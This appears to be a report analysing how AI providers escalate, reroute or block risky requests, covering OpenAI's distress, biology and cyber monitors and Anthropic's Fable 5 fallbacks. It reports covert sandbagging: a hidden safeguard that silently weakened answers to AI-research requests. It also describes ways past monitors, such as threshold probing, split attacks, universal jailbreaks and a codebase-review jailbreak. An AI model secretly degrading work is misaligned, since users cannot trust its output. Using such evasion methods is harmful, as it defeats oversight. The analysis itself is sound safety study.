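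Bhatti and Vaddina cite a classical limit on combining checks. If all the checks are wrong together on a share β of cases, a rule that always follows one of their verdicts can be right on at most 1 − β. This limit matters more under attack, because attackers look for the cases on which every check fails. A correlation between the checks' errors measured on ordinary traffic or old attacks may therefore understate how often they will fail together under new attacks.

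Adding a second check takes more computation and may cause more false alarms. If either check can block a request and each wrongly blocks a different 1% of harmless ones, together they block 2%. Requiring both to agree before blocking a request avoids this, but then an attacker has to fool only one.

### Lower thresholds

Lowering the threshold forces an attacker to disguise a request more thoroughly, which may make the answer less useful. Anthropic deliberately uses this defence in its safety margin. But a lower threshold makes flooding easier, since more harmless requests are already close to it.

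With human reviewers, a threshold can be too low even if nobody attacks the system. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25 cases, escalating every action let 57% of dangerous actions through, while escalating 64% of actions let 42% through. Both figures are high partly because most of the 125 actions Turan chose were difficult. Turan acknowledges that the best escalation rate is below 100% because the simulation assumes that reviewers tire.

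Unlike human reviewers, a classifier doesn't get tired, which is a reason to put one between a sensitive gate and the reviewers. It can filter out many of the gate's false alarms, provided that requests designed to trigger the gate don't also trigger the classifier.

### Random escalation

A fixed threshold, even a low one, leaves some requests that the gate never escalates. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo et al., 2026) makes this point about filters for training data, which encourage attackers to design inputs that fall just below the threshold. It proposes randomized checks based on Stackelberg security games, in which a defender commits to a strategy and an attacker observes it before choosing a target. The attacker may know how likely each check is, but not which checks will take place. Los Angeles International Airport and the US Coast Guard have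 used such games to plan patrols.

Dritsoula and colleagues show why randomness helps. In their model, the attacker gains a reward from each attack and incurs a penalty if detected. Suppose a detailed harmful request is worth 10 to the attacker, a vague one is worth 6, and the penalty is 8. If a fixed threshold never catches the detailed request, the attacker always sends it. If the operator catches it half the time, the detailed request's expected value falls to 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 6, no better than the vague one. The operator can achieve this by switching at random between a strict threshold and a lenient one, which causes fewer false alarms than always using the strict one. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) similarly concludes that the best defence is a random choice among threshold classifiers.

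The argument depends on the attacker facing a large penalty for detection. If a banned user can open a new account for free, the penalty might be only 3. The detailed request would then be worth 7 even if detection were certain, which is still more than the vague one. The calculation also treats the attacker as keeping the reward after detection, which fits human review after the AI has replied better than a classifier that blocks the answer.

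The same reasoning applies to an overloaded review queue. Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, point out that if analysts always investigate alerts in a fixed order, attackers can choose attacks whose alerts the analysts rarely reach. They trained a randomized policy for choosing alerts against a simulated attacker who knew the policy in full. It outperformed the alternatives in tests on network intrusion and fraud, and in nearly all cases it still did when some of the assumptions behind it were wrong. Yan and colleagues randomize the order in which auditors examine types of alert and cap the time spent on each type, so a flood of one type can't use up all the auditors' time. Neither study involved language models.

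Random escalation is inefficient for finding ordinary harmful requests. In the earlier invented example, 950,000 harmless and 10 harmful requests scored below 0.02. Escalating a random 1% of them would add about 9,500 checks and catch fewer than one harmful request per ten million requests screened. Random escalation would work better against a persistent attacker. If the second stage catches 90% of the harmful requests it receives, each low-scoring attempt has a 0.9% chance of detection, and 100 attempts have about a 60% chance of at least one detection. Detection only helps if the operator then acts against the account, not just the single request.

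Randomness has other drawbacks. Two users may send the same harmless question and get different treatment, which is hard to explain to the one who has to wait. If every retry gets a new random draw, a patient attacker will eventually get a lenient one, so it may be better to keep the same draw for an account over some period. The theory also usually assumes that an investigation reveals the truth. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) lists noisy or partial verification as an open problem, and a second stage that misses a tenth of harmful requests is an example of such verification.

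## Deployed systems at OpenAI: distress, biology and cybersecurity

OpenAI escalates three kinds of request, each to a different safeguard. ChatGPT messages that suggest distress go to a model that should answer more carefully. Biology exchanges go to a second classifier that can block them. In February 2026, OpenAI also began sending suspected hacking requests to a weaker model, though it has since changed that arrangement. Most of the evidence on how well these safeguards work comes from OpenAI.

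### Distress: a more careful model

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send conversations showing signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. It explained that reasoning models spend longer reasoning about the context before they answer, and that in its tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

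OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) supports the point about manipulation. When testers used a known jailbreak to ask for help with non-violent crime, ChatGPT's fast model gave an unsafe answer 6.6% of the time and the reasoning model 0.5%. For requests about violence, the rates were 5.2% and 0.1%. But these tests don't measure how well the models reply to a distressed person, who usually needs a good reply rather than a refusal.

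ChatGPT already had a router that sent harder questions to the reasoning model. It was trained partly on when users switched models and which answers they preferred. Those signals make sense for judging difficulty, but using them to route distressed users could be harmful. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to an earlier model, GPT-4o, after users noticed that it flattered them and even affirmed destructive emotions. Some users liked GPT-4o's manner and complained that its successor was cold. A distress gate trained on users' preferences might therefore learn to leave people with the model that is worse for them.

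Testing had begun by late September. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system switches models temporarily, one message at a time. A false alarm therefore affects only one reply. Turley also described a broader system than the one OpenAI had announced. It covered "sensitive and emotional topics" as well as acute distress, and it could send a message either to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. OpenAI's argument for reasoning models doesn't obviously apply to that version of GPT-5.

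Users complained that ChatGPT didn't tell them about the switch, and some found it patronizing. Much of the evidence for the complaint came from *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, in which a pseudonymous user, Lex (2025), examined 48 interactions with ChatGPT. The logs included the name of the model that wrote each reply. The model Lex had chosen answered "Distil that last reply for me", but a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety" answered "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", which used a pet name for the chatbot.

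This is good evidence that the system rerouted some harmless messages, but not of how often it did so. All the messages came from one person's tests, many of them about the chatbot's persona, and the two requests came at different points in the conversation. A gate that mistook affection for distress could have produced the same logs, so they don't establish Lex's conclusion that OpenAI was deliberately policing emotional attachment to the chatbot.

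Turley replied that ChatGPT names the active model when a user asks, and that the switch is similar to the existing one for questions that need more thought. That only partly answers the complaint, because a user who doesn't suspect a switch has no reason to ask.

The self-harm tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) don't settle the more important question of whether people get better replies when OpenAI reroutes their messages. The tests use deliberately difficult conversations in which typically no single message reveals the danger, and Astra handled them better than earlier models did. OpenAI ran the tests on the model alone and with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, but neither version tests routing. In a direct test, the default model and the more careful one would answer the same flagged messages, and clinicians would compare the replies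 without knowing which model wrote them.

### Biology: a topic check before a risk check

The first tier of OpenAI's biology monitor doesn't estimate risk at all. It is a fast classifier that decides whether an exchange is about biology, and it escalates everything that is. The second tier is a reasoning model that sorts the answer into one of three categories:

- help with weapons that has almost no legitimate use
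- practical help with designing, modifying or spreading a self-replicating agent, which could serve either a vaccine or a weapon
- general scientific explanation

The system then blocks the answer or lets the user see it. With GPT-5, it ran on all traffic to the reasoning models and checked users' messages, calls to outside tools and the final answers.

The snake venom question would always reach the second tier under this design. Inventing an innocent purpose doesn't help an attacker get past the first tier, because purpose doesn't affect the classifier's result. Hiding the subject is harder than inventing a purpose, particularly in a detailed answer. The drawback is that the second tier's more compute-intensive model also has to check many harmless requests, such as homework questions.

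For GPT-5, OpenAI reports figures from tests for ChatGPT agent, an earlier product that used the same monitors. The topic classifier had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%. The reasoning monitor was tested on hard cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. It had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7%, so more than a third of the cases it flagged were acceptable. OpenAI deliberately favoured recall and acknowledged that the system would sometimes block safe uses.

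In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI instead reports the two tiers' combined recall for biology and for cybersecurity, which uses the same design.

| Subject | Recall on prompts | Recall on answers | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The increase from 83.8% to 94.8% in biology doesn't show that the monitor improved, because the tests used different cases and the earlier figure covers only one tier. OpenAI describes the GPT-5.6 reasoning monitor as comparable to the one for GPT-5.5. It doesn't report precision with these figures, so readers can't tell how many harmless exchanges the system flagged to reach this recall.

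The checks on prompts and answers seem to miss many of the same cases. If "overall" in the table means that either check caught the case, and if all three columns use the same cases, independent errors would leave only 1.3% of biology cases and 5.1% of cybersecurity cases undetected. The system missed 5.2% and 19.4%. In cybersecurity, adding the prompt check to the answer check raised recall by only 0.8 percentage points. The prompt check can still be worth running because it can stop a request before the model starts to answer.

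GPT-5.6 also added a second kind of gate. In its two larger versions, Sol and Terra, probes monitor the answer as the model writes it. If they detect a likely harmful answer, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check decides whether to block the answer or continue. The topic check in these versions adds probes to the older classifier, and escalates the exchange if either the classifier or any probe flags it. This should reduce misses at the first tier but increase the work at the second.

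Nineteen people with biology PhDs spent about 380 hours red-teaming GPT-5 and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. According to OpenAI, only three produced specific information of practical use for a weapon, and the monitor would have blocked all three. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, found a jailbreak that got past every layer. It had details of the monitor's design and could read the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI was still patching the jailbreak when it published the system card, and argued that an ordinary user developing the attack would have triggered enough flags to get banned.

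GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, keeps the two tiers and the probes. The most useful new evidence comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, although OpenAI is the one reporting it. SecureBio sent requests to the models with their safeguards on:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |

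Astra's safeguards missed about half as many harmful requests as Sol's but refused almost five times as many harmless ones. If one biology request in 10,000 is harmful, then out of a million biology requests, Astra would refuse about 17 more harmful ones than Sol and about 37,000 more harmless ones. That is worthwhile only if answering a harmful request is more than about 2,200 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. The increase in refusals of harmless requests may be smaller in practice if SecureBio's harmless requests were more suspicious than ordinary biology questions. The figures also combine the monitor's blocks with the model's own refusals, so they don't show how much escalation contributed.

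### Cybersecurity: from a weaker model to an extra check

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as highly capable at hacking. Classifiers looked for suspicious activity and sent risky traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may want to repair the program or attack it.

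In February, OpenAI was restricting accounts and said it planned to move to request-level checks in most cases. If a developer sends 100 requests a day and five concern security, a request-level check can disrupt those five, while an account restriction can disrupt all 100. But a system that judges each request separately can miss someone who splits an attack into innocent-looking steps.

As of GPT-5.6, either a single request or a high volume of recent risky requests can trigger additional checks, according to OpenAI's help page. In the second case, the checks may temporarily run on every request from the account, including those unrelated to security or biology, and new suspicious activity extends the period. Negative feedback on a response doesn't lift the checks immediately, and users whose legitimate requests are repeatedly blocked have to contact support.

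The second stage had also changed. A flagged GPT-5.6 user waits for another check and then gets either the full answer or a block, whereas flagged users previously got an answer from a weaker model automatically. The user can choose to retry with Luna, a faster and less capable version, but OpenAI says this control won't switch models without telling the user. The change is better for wrongly flagged users whom the second check clears, since they only face a delay, but those it wrongly blocks are worse off than users who received an answer from GPT-5.2.

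The account's history matters even more for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers capable of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refuses a wider range of security requests from accounts that OpenAI judges to be higher risk, and the monitors consider more context for these users.

**Access for verified users.** Since February, security professionals have been able to regain access by verifying their identity, and companies have been able to apply for whole teams. This program, Trusted Access for Cyber, gives the system evidence about the user that no classifier can get from the request. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a request for code that demonstrates a published vulnerability. The system flags the request if it comes from an ordinary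 user but gives a verified user working code. If the verified user then asks to run the attack against a live system, GPT-5.5 declines. GPT-5.5-Cyber complies, but it is a more permissive model that OpenAI offers to a smaller group.

Verified accounts are therefore valuable to steal, and OpenAI requires extra protection against phishing for access to its most permissive models. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two levels of access for approved defenders, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), Blue gives access to GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, and Red gives access to the specialized GPT-5.6-Cyber.

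**False alarms.** In February, OpenAI expected its safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic". Even if that forecast was accurate, the safeguards could still heavily burden security workers. For example, if security work makes up 0.5% of traffic and the system reroutes 0.1% of traffic, all of it security work, a fifth of security work goes to the weaker model.

There is some outside evidence of such a burden. Axios reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates, though across several companies' models. OpenAI has also warned that Astra's checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks that don't appear related to security.

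Many of these refusals follow OpenAI's policy of withholding some kinds of help from everyone it hasn't verified, so they aren't classifier errors. In OpenAI's tests of defensive tasks, Astra with standard safeguards completed 2.4% of the tasks that involved writing a demonstration exploit, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue. For authorized simulated attacks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. An audit that counted only departures from the policy as false alarms would miss most of the help that unverified defenders lose.

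**Misses.** The monitor had 80.6% recall for GPT-5.6, so it missed about one in five of the risky cybersecurity cases in OpenAI's test. OpenAI argues that serious attacks take dozens to hundreds of steps, so an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each one would make little progress. If ten harmful steps each had an independent 19.4% chance of getting through, all ten would succeed less than once in ten million attempts. But the steps aren't independent if one jailbreak works for all of them.

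OpenAI therefore used automated attacks to search for such universal jailbreaks. With blocking turned off, the best one let GPT-5.6 Sol complete 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks, nearly matching the 83.6% it completed without a jailbreak. Turning blocking on reduced this to 10.0%. Further changes reduced it to zero, but only for this attack, which OpenAI had already studied. The drop from 83.0% to 10.0% is strong evidence that the monitor adds protection when the model's own refusals fail.

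According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards, and a configuration problem prevented it from verifying the final fix. It found more jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours, and these didn't appear to weaken the model's abilities. Unlike ordinary attackers, the institute could see the monitor's reasoning and live classifier labels. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks reported to it, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

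For Astra, OpenAI reports that four private red-teaming organizations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and it then addressed those jailbreaks. These arrangements keep changing, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists system cards for two later models, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Cyber.

### What happens to a wrongly flagged user

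Sending distressed users to a more careful model assumes that false alarms do little harm, but the complaints suggest that they do more than delay the user. Someone who chose a model for its manner gets a different one, possibly in the middle of an intimate conversation, and may feel that OpenAI has treated their affection as a sign of illness. The threshold for switching can be low if the second model is at least as good for everyone, because a false alarm then takes only a little of the user's time.

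The original Codex arrangement was based on the assumption that a wrongly flagged user could manage with a less capable model, at least until they verified their identity. Anthropic's fallback from its Fable models relies on a similar assumption. The assumption is reasonable for a student with a simple question, but much less so for a defender who urgently needs to reproduce a flaw that attackers are using. Verification makes such errors less harmful for users who qualify, but it has no real equivalent for distress, because proof of identity doesn't show how someone is feeling.

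Neither arrangement would suit the other problem. A less capable fallback model would serve a distressed user poorly, and a more careful but also more capable model would give a hacker more help whenever its caution failed. The gate's score alone can't determine where to send a flagged request, because that depends on whether the user should get a better answer or a less powerful one.

OpenAI also told developers and ChatGPT users about a switch in different ways. In February 2026, developers could see which model had responded in their request logs and in a notice in the newest test version of the Codex command-line tool, with other versions to follow, while ChatGPT users had to ask which model was responding. If OpenAI were worried that notices help people find the gate's threshold, it would more likely have notified ChatGPT users than developers, since hackers have far more reason to look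 for the threshold than people in distress. Developers need to know which model wrote their code, but a person confiding in a chatbot also has good reason to want to know when a different model starts answering.

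## Deployed system at Anthropic: Claude Fable 5's fallback to weaker models

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it used fallback on a larger scale than OpenAI had for suspected hacking. Classifiers checked every request, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the ones they flagged. Anthropic described classifiers for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using Claude's answers to train a competing model). Users saw a notice whenever the switch happened. A small group of security organizations received Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards.

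Anthropic made the classifiers broad so it could release the model sooner. Most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, went to Opus 4.8. One reason was a test in which Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. It did better than specialized protein models, though Anthropic hadn't trained it for the task. The virus is used to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

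### When a weaker answer is better than a refusal

A fallback harms a wrongly flagged user less than a refusal does, so an operator can flag requests that are less suspicious. Suppose that answering a harmful request does 10,000 units of harm, refusing a harmless one does 10, and giving a harmless user the weaker model's answer does 2. The best choice depends on how much harm the weaker model can do.

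| Harm if the weaker model answers a harmful request | Answer normally | Fall back | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Risk below 1 in 4,501 | Risk between 1 in 4,501 and 1 in 126 | Risk above 1 in 126 |
| 9,000 | Risk below 1 in 1,001 | Never | Risk above 1 in 1,001 |

In the second row, the weaker model is almost as dangerous as the stronger one, and falling back is never the best option. Even in the first row, the operator should refuse the most suspicious requests outright. Opus 4.8's own safeguards may block some of these.

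The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that Fable 5 scored 53.3% on Humanity's Last Exam and the fallback, Opus 4.8, scored 45.7%. Public test scores like these give only a rough idea of how much weaker the fallback was, and they don't measure how much less help it would give someone planning an attack.

According to Anthropic's early data, the classifiers triggered a fallback in less than 5% of sessions. For comparison, the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refused 0.05% of exchanges, although a session can contain many exchanges and a refusal is worse for the user than a fallback.

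The average also doesn't show who was affected. Benchmark results suggest that a chemist could have met the fallback constantly while most users never saw it. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports Fable 5's results on GPQA Diamond, the difficult science questions mentioned in the red-teaming section. Its accuracy was 93.18%, but only 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, so the safeguards must have blocked at least 37% of the questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and 17.6% of those where the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8. The combined rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards intervened in about 15% of tasks.

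Developers who built products on Fable 5 had to set up the fallback themselves. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that each request needed its own fallback setting, and a flagged request without one was refused. Resending the request didn't help, because the flagged text was still in the conversation. The paper advises developers to keep a conversation that contains flagged text on the weaker model.

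According to their guide, when a classifier stops an answer partway through, Opus 4.8 continues from the text that Fable 5 has already written, and the user keeps everything sent so far. This is convenient if the classifier was wrong, but if it was right, the weaker model starts with help from the stronger one. An operator should therefore also test the fallback model on answers that the stronger model has begun, because testing it only on harmful requests without these partial answers would underestimate what the user could get.

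### The hidden safeguard

Fable 5's fourth safeguard worked differently. Anthropic disclosed in its system card that the model would identify requests aimed at developing frontier language models and make its answers less effective without notifying the user. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes a "huge outcry" in response. Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologized and said that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those about biology and hacking.

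Willison reproduces Anthropic's explanation for hiding a safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. Anthropic says a hidden one can target a narrower set of requests, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false alarms.

The argument that fallback notices help attackers probe the classifier is sound but limited. Suppose an attacker has seven versions of a request, ordered from vague to explicit, and the classifier flags every version beyond some point. If each fallback comes with a notice, the attacker can find the most explicit version that passes in at most three attempts, by starting in the middle and halving the remaining range each time. The operator can make that version less useful by flagging a wider range of requests around the harmful ones, but this also affects more harmless users. If the safeguard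 is hidden, the attacker has to judge whether each answer is worse than it should be, which is difficult for someone who needed the answer, though comparing it with another model's answer would help.

But honest users have the same difficulty. A researcher who asks for code to test a new training method might get deliberately weakened code and conclude that the method doesn't work. The researcher can't tell whether the problem is the idea, the wording of the request or the safeguard. A user who sees a visible fallback can reword the request, use another model or complain. Complaints also help the operator find false alarms. A hidden safeguard produces hardly any complaints, so nobody outside Anthropic could check that it had "very few false positives".

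Hidden weakening also goes further than OpenAI's unannounced switches in ChatGPT, where users could at least ask which model was answering. The possibility of hidden weakening can make people doubt even answers that no safeguard has changed. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* praises Anthropic for changing course quickly but argues that the change doesn't fully restore trust.

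Some critics object to the restriction itself, whether or not users can see it. Willison would prefer Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who argues that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific and technological progress. Other commentators were less concerned. Fortune notes that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, focused on the model's performance rather than the restrictions.

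Anthropic kept the restriction, which currently applies to a narrow set of tasks, such as building the infrastructure for training a model across many machines.

Some people may not notice even a visible fallback. Bricken and colleagues explain that if a classifier blocks a streamed request before any text appears, the stream begins with the weaker model's answer, and the developer has to check the usage record to see which model wrote it. People using the developer's product learn of the switch only if the developer tells them.

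### The safety margin and the four cyber categories

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made Fable 5's safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch. A request had to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier. The margin also limits what an attacker gains from a disguise that only partly works.

Suppose a rewording cuts the classifier's estimated odds of harm to a tenth. A dangerous request's score would fall from 0.5 to about 0.09, and a mildly suspicious one's from 0.1 to about 0.01. With a threshold of 0.02, only the mildly suspicious request would get through, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak, but with a threshold of 0.3, both would. A disguise that made a dangerous request look entirely ordinary would get past either threshold.

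In a later post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity tasks into four categories and described how the classifiers should treat each one.

| Category | What the tasks have in common | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | They help attackers far more than defenders, are openly criminal or can do very great harm | Writing ransomware | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Security professionals do them routinely, but they imitate real attacks | An authorized test break-in | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
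| Low-risk dual use | They tend to help defenders more | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | They offer little or no chance of abuse | Debugging | Allow |

Most of the safety margin falls in the third category, and some of it in the fourth. Anthropic would prefer to allow many of the requests it blocks there.

For authorized break-ins, the category depends on who is asking and whether the system's owner has agreed. The request may not include that information, but user verification can provide it. For vulnerability finding, the category depends on which flaws the answer identifies. Anthropic wants to let Fable 5 find flaws that other widely available models can find, but not those that only top experts could. A user can ask for both in the same words, by submitting a program and requesting a security review. A classifier that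 reads only the request can't determine which kind of flaw the program contains. One that reads the answer is more likely to classify it correctly, but must still estimate how hard the flaw would have been for other models to find.

The boundary also moves over time. Once a competitor releases a model that finds harder flaws, those flaws become low-risk by this definition, even though they are just as damaging as before.

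### The Amazon report and the export controls

Anthropic had tested the cyber safeguards extensively before the launch. An outside bounty program found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. One outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its single-message requests for harmful cyber help, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic warned that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks was probably impossible.

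Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, three days after the launch. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

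Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying this standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

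Anthropic's main evidence that the behaviour was low-risk is that less capable models could do the same things. Several, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

If those tests are right, the Amazon researchers obtained nothing that an attacker couldn't have got elsewhere. But the technique could be more dangerous than the tests suggest, because the flaws it reveals depend on the program the user submits. Anthropic says the reported technique exposed no capability unique to its strongest models, but testing the vulnerabilities in the report can't rule out that the same request might reveal a subtler flaw in another program, one that weaker models would miss. Anthropic also describes the behaviour as routine defensive work, which fits the exploit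 demonstration poorly because its own categories put exploit development under high-risk dual use.

There are few independent views on how severe the bypass was. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) wrote only that users had got around the restriction on cyberattacks within days. He did not assess how much this would help an attacker. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the most relevant outside opinion, but Anthropic reported it, and it concerns the safeguards in general. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, welcomed Fable 5's return to its platform in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, but it sells access to the model, so it isn't disinterested.

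Schneier and Anthropic may not disagree about the facts. A safeguard can fail within days, in that someone gets a blocked answer out of it, and still prevent attackers from getting broad help.

### The retrained classifier

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier on the behaviour described in the report. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

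The 99% figure applies to one known technique. As with OpenAI's fix for a jailbreak it had already studied, success against that technique is weak evidence of success against new ones.

The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, so outsiders can't weigh these false alarms against the benefit. The benefit may have been small for the reported behaviour, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stopped the request, the user could still get the answer. The fix would be more valuable if it also prevented Fable 5 from finding flaws that Opus 4.8 can't.

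After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4, on which it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The rating depends on four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how easily someone can turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker can find out about it

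If the first score is 0, the jailbreak rates 0 overall. The Amazon finding would rate 0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct and complete.

Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it then, when no other tool could, would have rated highly. The same jailbreak would rate 0 now, because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to measure what one jailbreak adds, but it can't show whether the industry's models have become more dangerous overall, because every new release raises the baseline for judging the next jailbreak.

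### The August biology update

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a change in the opposite direction, which reduced biology-related fallbacks across its products by about 85% in its tests. It had rewritten the rules for which biology requests the classifier should flag, describing harmless uses in detail, and had consulted experts inside and outside the company. It then generated new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier.

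Most of the improvement was for everyday health questions, such as interpreting laboratory results, and for education. Healthcare professionals could also get more help with clinical tasks. Professional researchers gained much less, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback.

The 85% reduction in fallbacks doesn't measure how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. An operator can reduce fallbacks by training a classifier that better separates harmful from harmless requests, which needn't increase misses, or by flagging less of everything, which probably would. Suppose the old classifier flagged 100,000 biology requests, 20 of them harmful, and the new one flags 15,000 of the same requests. The reduction is 85% whether those 15,000 include all 20 harmful requests or none.

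Whether the update was worthwhile would depend on the number of extra misses. If answering a harmful request is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary fallback, removing 85,000 unnecessary fallbacks justifies at most eight extra misses. If it is 100,000 times as bad, even one extra miss would outweigh the benefit.

There is some reason to think the update improved the classifier and didn't just make it more lenient. The launch version flagged almost all biology requests, so explicitly exempting questions about symptoms or homework could remove many false alarms without affecting requests about weapons. Anthropic also says it verified that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. But "generally" could describe a miss rate of 1% or 10%, and the announcement gives no number. Anthropic could have run the old and new classifiers on the same harmful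 requests, including disguised ones, and reported how many each missed. An attacker might also exploit the new exemptions by presenting a weapons question as clinical work, so that test should include disguises written with the new rules in mind.

### Later models

By August, the fallback for biology was Opus 5, a more capable model than Opus 4.8. A more capable fallback makes false alarms less harmful, but it also gives more help to any malicious user it doesn't refuse. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* defends the choice by saying that Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at long research projects that could lead to dangerous discoveries.

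Opus 5.5 was capable enough in biology to need classifiers like Fable 5's. Anthropic's current rules therefore give it a fallback of its own.

| Subject of the flagged request | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Frontier language model development | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
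| Extracting the model's reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Users want the fallback to be nearly as good as the model they chose, but it protects against misuse only while it is much less capable of dangerous work. The table shows this conflict, which will recur as models improve. Anthropic has to reassess the gap in dangerous capabilities separately for each subject. Opus 5 is currently an acceptable fallback for biology but itself falls back to Opus 4.8 for hacking.

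The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. Anthropic warns that text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block. For example, a web page about viruses could cause a conversation to switch to a weaker model. In Claude's apps, the conversation then stays on that model until the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation instead.

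Anthropic has also made it more expensive to probe the safeguards. At launch, it did not charge for requests that the classifiers blocked before any output. It now charges for these requests if they concern biology, distillation or frontier model development, to disrupt coordinated attacks. As of September 2026, these categories had the lowest false-alarm rates, so fewer innocent users pay for the classifiers' mistakes. Blocked hacking requests are still free, which suggests Anthropic considers its cyber classifiers less precise.

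The charge for blocked requests is probably too small to stop a serious attacker. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens, so a blocked request of 1,000 tokens costs 0.8 cents. Red-teamers made 198,000 requests against the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. That many blocked requests of this length would cost about $1,600.

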